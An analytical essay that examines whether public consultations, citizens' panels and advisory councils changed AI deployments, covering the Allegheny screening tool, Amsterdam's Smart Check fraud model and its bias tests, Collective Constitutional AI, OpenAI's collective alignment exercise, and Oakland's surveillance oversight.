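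The American consultation was about models with published weights, the Colombian one about a draft roadmap for ethical AI, and the Australian one about responsible AI in general.

| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open for replies | 20 February to 27 March 2024 | 29 January to 6 February 2024 | 1 June to 4 August 2023 |
| Replies | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Largest group | Individuals, 74% | Academics, 57.5% | Individuals, 36% of published replies |
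| Evidence of use | A general statement that officials had listened | A general statement that replies had improved the roadmap | A report linking comments to measures |

None of the governments advertised its consultation widely. The American agency asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most respondents answered only a few. Colombia published its final roadmap six days after the consultation closed. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that it had analysed the replies carefully and used the relevant ones, but the final roadmap kept the draft's structure and content and marked no changes.

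The American case shows why a decision that matches public comments is poor evidence that the comments influenced it. Anonymous commenters strongly favoured open models, and in July 2024 the agency advised against restricting published weights for the time being. The comments may have persuaded the agency, or it may have already held that view. Outsiders can't tell which, because the agency didn't explain how the comments affected its report.

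Australia did better. Many replies had asked for specialised oversight, and the government responded by setting up a temporary expert group to design safeguards. Aaronson and Moreno still conclude that none of the three governments was responsive, which seems a little harsh on Australia. But the group operated only until September 2024, and creating an advisory body is a much smaller step than changing a deployment.

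### Allegheny County and the question nobody asked

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect, the tool uses county records to estimate how likely the child is to come to harm within two years, according to the county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. Staff consider this estimate when deciding whether to investigate.

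In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) examined 22 public documents about three American systems, eight of them about this tool. They noted whose voices each document included, how it described people's contributions and how it justified decisions. They also looked for objections that people had made elsewhere but the official documents left out.

The most important missing objection was critics' argument that the tool's premise treats poverty as a sign that parents are dangerous. Pandey and Saxena found no official document that recorded this objection as something to consider, even if only to reject it. They conclude that the process had excluded it before participation began.

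In 2014 the county asked for bids to build decision-support tools, so it already intended to have a tool when the later meetings took place. People there discussed whether the tool would collect new data about families, and presenters answered that it used only data the county already owned. The ethical review concentrated on accuracy, and the reviewers found it hard to imagine an ethical argument against using the most accurate tool available. Someone who thought the county should not score families at all had no obvious opportunity to say so.

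The county's process evaluation lists staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge among those involved, but Pandey and Saxena found no evidence in any of the documents that affected families took part.

By contrast, Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019) describes community engagement as a priority throughout the project and counts six meetings about the tool, three of them at an early stage. It also cites an independent ethical review and outside evaluations. In December 2018 the county introduced a second version with a new algorithm and different data. But Allegheny County's *Developing Predictive Risk Models Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2019) attributes this version to an impact evaluation and the county's commitment to improvement, not to anything residents had said.

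Documents show what officials recorded, which may not be everything people said. A parent may well have brought up poverty at a meeting where nobody wrote it down. But the county could hardly act later on an objection it had not recorded.

The staff had more visible influence than the families. Pandey and Saxena cite research which found that the algorithm alone would have produced a 20% disparity in investigation rates between Black and white children. The county let staff overrule the score, and they reduced the disparity to 9% by using their own judgement.

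### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model is unusually well documented because the city gave journalists several versions of it and ran tests for them on real data. The city began designing the model, called Smart Check, in 2019. That year, the public learned that the national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. The authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

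In Amsterdam, caseworkers decide which benefit applications to send to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit people's homes. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. Smart Check was meant to make this decision instead, sending fewer people to investigators but more whose applications warranted investigation. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

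The safeguards were extensive. The city chose a type of model whose predictions people can inspect. The model used 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city consulted its data protection officer, a personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved. One employee would check each flagged application, a second would investigate it and a third would make the final decision, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*.

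Officials first presented Smart Check to the Participation Council in the autumn of 2021, about two years after design had begun. The council's members, up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, advised the city on welfare. Two more meetings did not persuade the council, and in March 2022 it advised the city to stop. It argued that the experiment affected people's fundamental rights, and that processing everyone's data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

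The developers removed age and other variables that could lead to discrimination, and continued the project. The council then stopped taking part. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, thought the council would never have supported it. He may have been right. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports that offering benefit recipients a hypothetical right of appeal only slightly increased their trust in AI and did not change their basic rejection of it. But people who still say no after hearing about the safeguards have given their answer, and they haven't necessarily misunderstood the question.

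### The bias tests and the pilot

In May 2022 the city tested its first model on recent applications. Investigators rechecked those it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, much as in a shadow deployment. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for how the model treated two groups.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
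|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing wrong who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who had nothing wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the first three measures, the model was biased against people without Dutch nationality. By the last, it was biased against Dutch nationals, because it was wrong more often when it flagged them. When the true rate of problems differs between groups, nobody can equalise all these measures at once. The city decided to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, so that each group would face needless investigations at the same rate. This was a reasonable value judgement, and benefit recipients could have helped to make it, but their council had already withdrawn.

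The developers then changed how much weight the model gave to different past cases. In tests, this nearly eliminated the gap between people with Western and non-Western nationalities. The model also appeared about 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

The city next tried the new version on nearly 1,600 live applications. It says the pilot ran from April to August 2023, while Lighthouse Reports says it began in June. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than others and women 22% more often than men. The model also sent more people to investigators, although its purpose was to send fewer.

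Investigations probably increased because problem cases were far more common in the model's training data than among the applicants it would assess. More than half of the past cases used for training had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of applicants. The city could have corrected this by raising the score needed to flag someone, but the reversed bias was harder to explain.

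Accounts of Smart Check's performance conflict. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, reports that the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that the model was hardly any better than caseworkers at identifying applications worth investigating. The pilot could not resolve this conflict because the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' screening, so there was no comparison group.

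The sample was also small. Suppose it had included 800 men, of whom the model wrongly flagged 80, and 800 women, of whom it wrongly flagged 98. Women would have been wrongly flagged about 22% more often, but chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 15% of the time. The city's description of the bias analysis as inconclusive is therefore plausible.

### What stopped Smart Check

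In early November 2023, Hans de Zwart, a digital rights researcher who had advised the city on its algorithms, recommended ending Smart Check. Later that month, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped it. The elected city council, which had learned of the project only in March 2023, agreed with the decision in April 2024. By then, the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

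The timing suggests that the city stopped Smart Check because of the pilot's results rather than the Participation Council's objection. The city continued the project for 20 months after the objection, but stopped it within a few months of seeing the results. Groot Wassink said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm that turned out to be heavily biased.

De Koning's team had seen the same results but wanted another 12 months to improve the model. The pilot's published goals, such as less bias and fewer false positives, included no stopping rule that could settle the disagreement. Groot Wassink stopped the project because the city could not be certain of preventing discrimination, which put the burden of proof on the system. If he had required proof that the system did discriminate, the project might have continued, because the analysis was inconclusive.

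The Participation Council may have helped create that strict standard by making discrimination the central issue, but the childcare scandal or de Zwart's advice could have had the same effect without the council. The council's only clearly traceable effect is that the developers removed variables from the model after hearing its objections.

After stopping the project, the city went back to caseworkers, who wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than other people, according to the city's own analysis. The process was still unfair, so participation can influence a decision without improving the result for everyone it affects.

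The city abolished the Participation Council in January 2024, citing an evaluation that found the council was not working properly (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). There is no evidence that this was a punishment for opposing Smart Check. A year later, the city created a new advisory council, governed by the *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025). The city's executive appoints the members and must expressly consider advice that arrives on time, usually within six weeks, but doesn't have to follow it. Former members of the old council cannot join, so that other people get a turn, but this also excludes the claimants who learned most from Smart Check.

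### Asking people how a model should behave

AI developers have asked the public how their models should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, ran an experiment called *Collective Constitutional AI*. Anthropic trains its models partly on a *constitution*, a list of principles for judging their answers. In the experiment, about 1,000 Americans, chosen to resemble the adult population, helped write one.

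Participants used an online tool called Polis to vote on short statements about how an AI system should behave, and could add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers turned statements with broad support across groups into a constitution. It overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution by about half. They then trained two similar models, one on the public constitution and one on Anthropic's.

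This comparison shows what the public's principles changed. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them similarly helpful and harmless, but the public model showed less bias in all nine social categories that the researchers tested, including disability. In March 2024 Anthropic reported that, based on this work, it had added a principle about accessibility for disabled people to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. This was a small but traceable change to a widely used product. The researchers also influenced the result considerably, since they decided which statements to remove and how to turn the rest into principles.

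For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to sensitive questions, and compared their choices with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. People mostly agreed with the document. Where they didn't, OpenAI drafted amendments, adopted some and explained why it had postponed or rejected others. For example, it postponed allowing erotica for adults and decided against allowing more political content tailored to particular people.

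OpenAI's explanations make the effect of public input easier to trace than it is in most government consultations. Participants could influence how a system answered questions about politics or disability, but neither company asked them whether it should release a model at all, or who should get it, such as schools or employers.

### A citizens' panel that met too late

According to Openresearch.amsterdam, a citizens' panel aimed at shaping the future of AI in Europe began work in Belgium in February 2024. Belgium then held the rotating presidency of the Council of the European Union, and its government brought together 60 people chosen by lottery. They met over three weekends and drew up recommendations for European leaders.

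The panel's recommendations had little chance of changing the EU AI Act, because negotiators had already agreed on its main contents in December 2023. The panel could still influence how governments applied the law or what they did next. But the EU's strategic agenda for 2024 to 2029, which its leaders adopted in June 2024, treats AI mainly as a technology in which Europe should build its own capacity. Leaders had economic and military reasons to want that anyway, so the agenda is weak evidence that they listened to the panel.

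In 2024, Amsterdam tried to improve the timing of public participation by setting up a citizens' panel to work alongside experts and officials throughout the development of an image recognition system for public spaces. According to Openresearch.amsterdam's *Citizen panel*, members have developed a nuanced understanding of the technology and can express their wishes while the city designs it. This is a much better start than Smart Check had, but the members' understanding of the system does not show that they have changed it.

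### Timing, authority and the right to refuse

Pandey and Saxena also studied police surveillance in Detroit and Oakland. Detroit's police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input or the city council's approval. Civil rights groups opposed it for years, but the council voted to extend the contract in 2020. A 2021 law requires a public hearing and a council vote before the police acquire new surveillance technology. The law exempts urgent situations, which the police can define for themselves.

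Oakland gave residents a stronger position through its Privacy Advisory Commission, created in 2016 and made up of volunteers from outside the police. Before the city acquires surveillance technology, the city council must consider the commission's recommendation and decide that the benefits outweigh the costs. In July 2019, with the commission's support, the council banned the city from using facial recognition.

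Even this system depends on the police cooperating, because the commission can do little to review a technology without knowing what it does. Its nine members have no full-time staff to collect that information. A lawsuit in 2021 claimed that the police and the city attorney had withheld documents the commission had asked for.

| Case | When people had their say | Power to refuse | Response | Traceable change |
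|---|---|---|---|---|
| US consultation | Before the agency's report | None | General statement | None shown |
| Colombian consultation | Days before the final roadmap | None | General statement | None shown |
| Australian consultation | While policy was being made | None | Report linking comments to measures | Temporary expert group |
| Allegheny | After the county had sought bids for a tool | None | Answers about data | None from affected families |
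| Smart Check | Two years into design | None | Changes to the model | Variables removed |
| Oakland | Before each purchase | Held by the city council | Council must consider advice | Ban on facial recognition |
| Collective Constitutional AI | During research | None | Voluntary | One principle in Claude 3 |
| OpenAI's exercise | With models already in use | None | Voluntary, with reasons | Some amendments to the Model Spec |
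| Belgian panel | After agreement on the AI Act | None | No binding duty | None in the Act |

People with no power to refuse still won changes in several cases, but mostly to how a system worked. Oakland is the clearest example of participation helping to prevent a use altogether, and elected politicians made the final decision there. This fits Arnstein's argument that people need power over the result as well as a chance to speak.

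Pandey and Saxena attribute Oakland's partial success to four conditions: an existing legal right to refuse, a review body independent of the police, a burden of proof on the city, and yearly reports. All four sound useful, but Oakland had them together, along with experienced local campaigners, so we can't tell from its example which of them mattered most.

Pandey and Saxena also argue that official records systematically leave out the demands that would restrict an institution most. Amsterdam is a counterexample, because the city's own account reports that the Participation Council wanted to end Smart Check. The council still could not stop the pilot. A duty to record objections is therefore not enough unless there is also a duty to answer them or someone with the power to act on them.

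### How much these cases can show

These cases show that participation can change an AI system and that a clear objection can fail to stop one, but not how often either happens. Even if advisory groups had failed to stop a system in all five of five randomly chosen cases, their true success rate could still be as high as 45%, by the reasoning behind the rule of three. These cases also aren't a random sample. Researchers and journalists tend to study projects that cause a dispute or leave many documents, so they may miss a school that quietly dropped an AI tutor after parents complained.

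Only Collective Constitutional AI had a proper comparison, and it compared two models rather than two deployment decisions. For the other cases, we can only guess what would have happened without participation.

Organisations could cheaply reduce the guesswork about whether a panel changed a decision. Before the panel meets, a city could give an auditor its detailed plan, including the settings it expects to use and whether it expects to go ahead. The auditor would later compare the plan with what the city did and ask officials to explain each difference. This would stop the city from crediting the panel with changes officials had already planned, although the remaining differences could still have other causes.

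A trial could go further by randomly assigning towns that are considering the same benefits software to one of two groups. With 64 towns, half would have a panel of claimants that could refuse the software, and half would hold an ordinary consultation. If 10% of the towns with consultations and 40% of those with panels rejected or substantially changed the software, the trial would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers would also need to track what happened to claimants afterwards, because a panel can reject a good system or accept a bad one. The main difficulty would be recruiting 64 councils, since each would have to agree that claimants could overrule it if it were assigned a panel.
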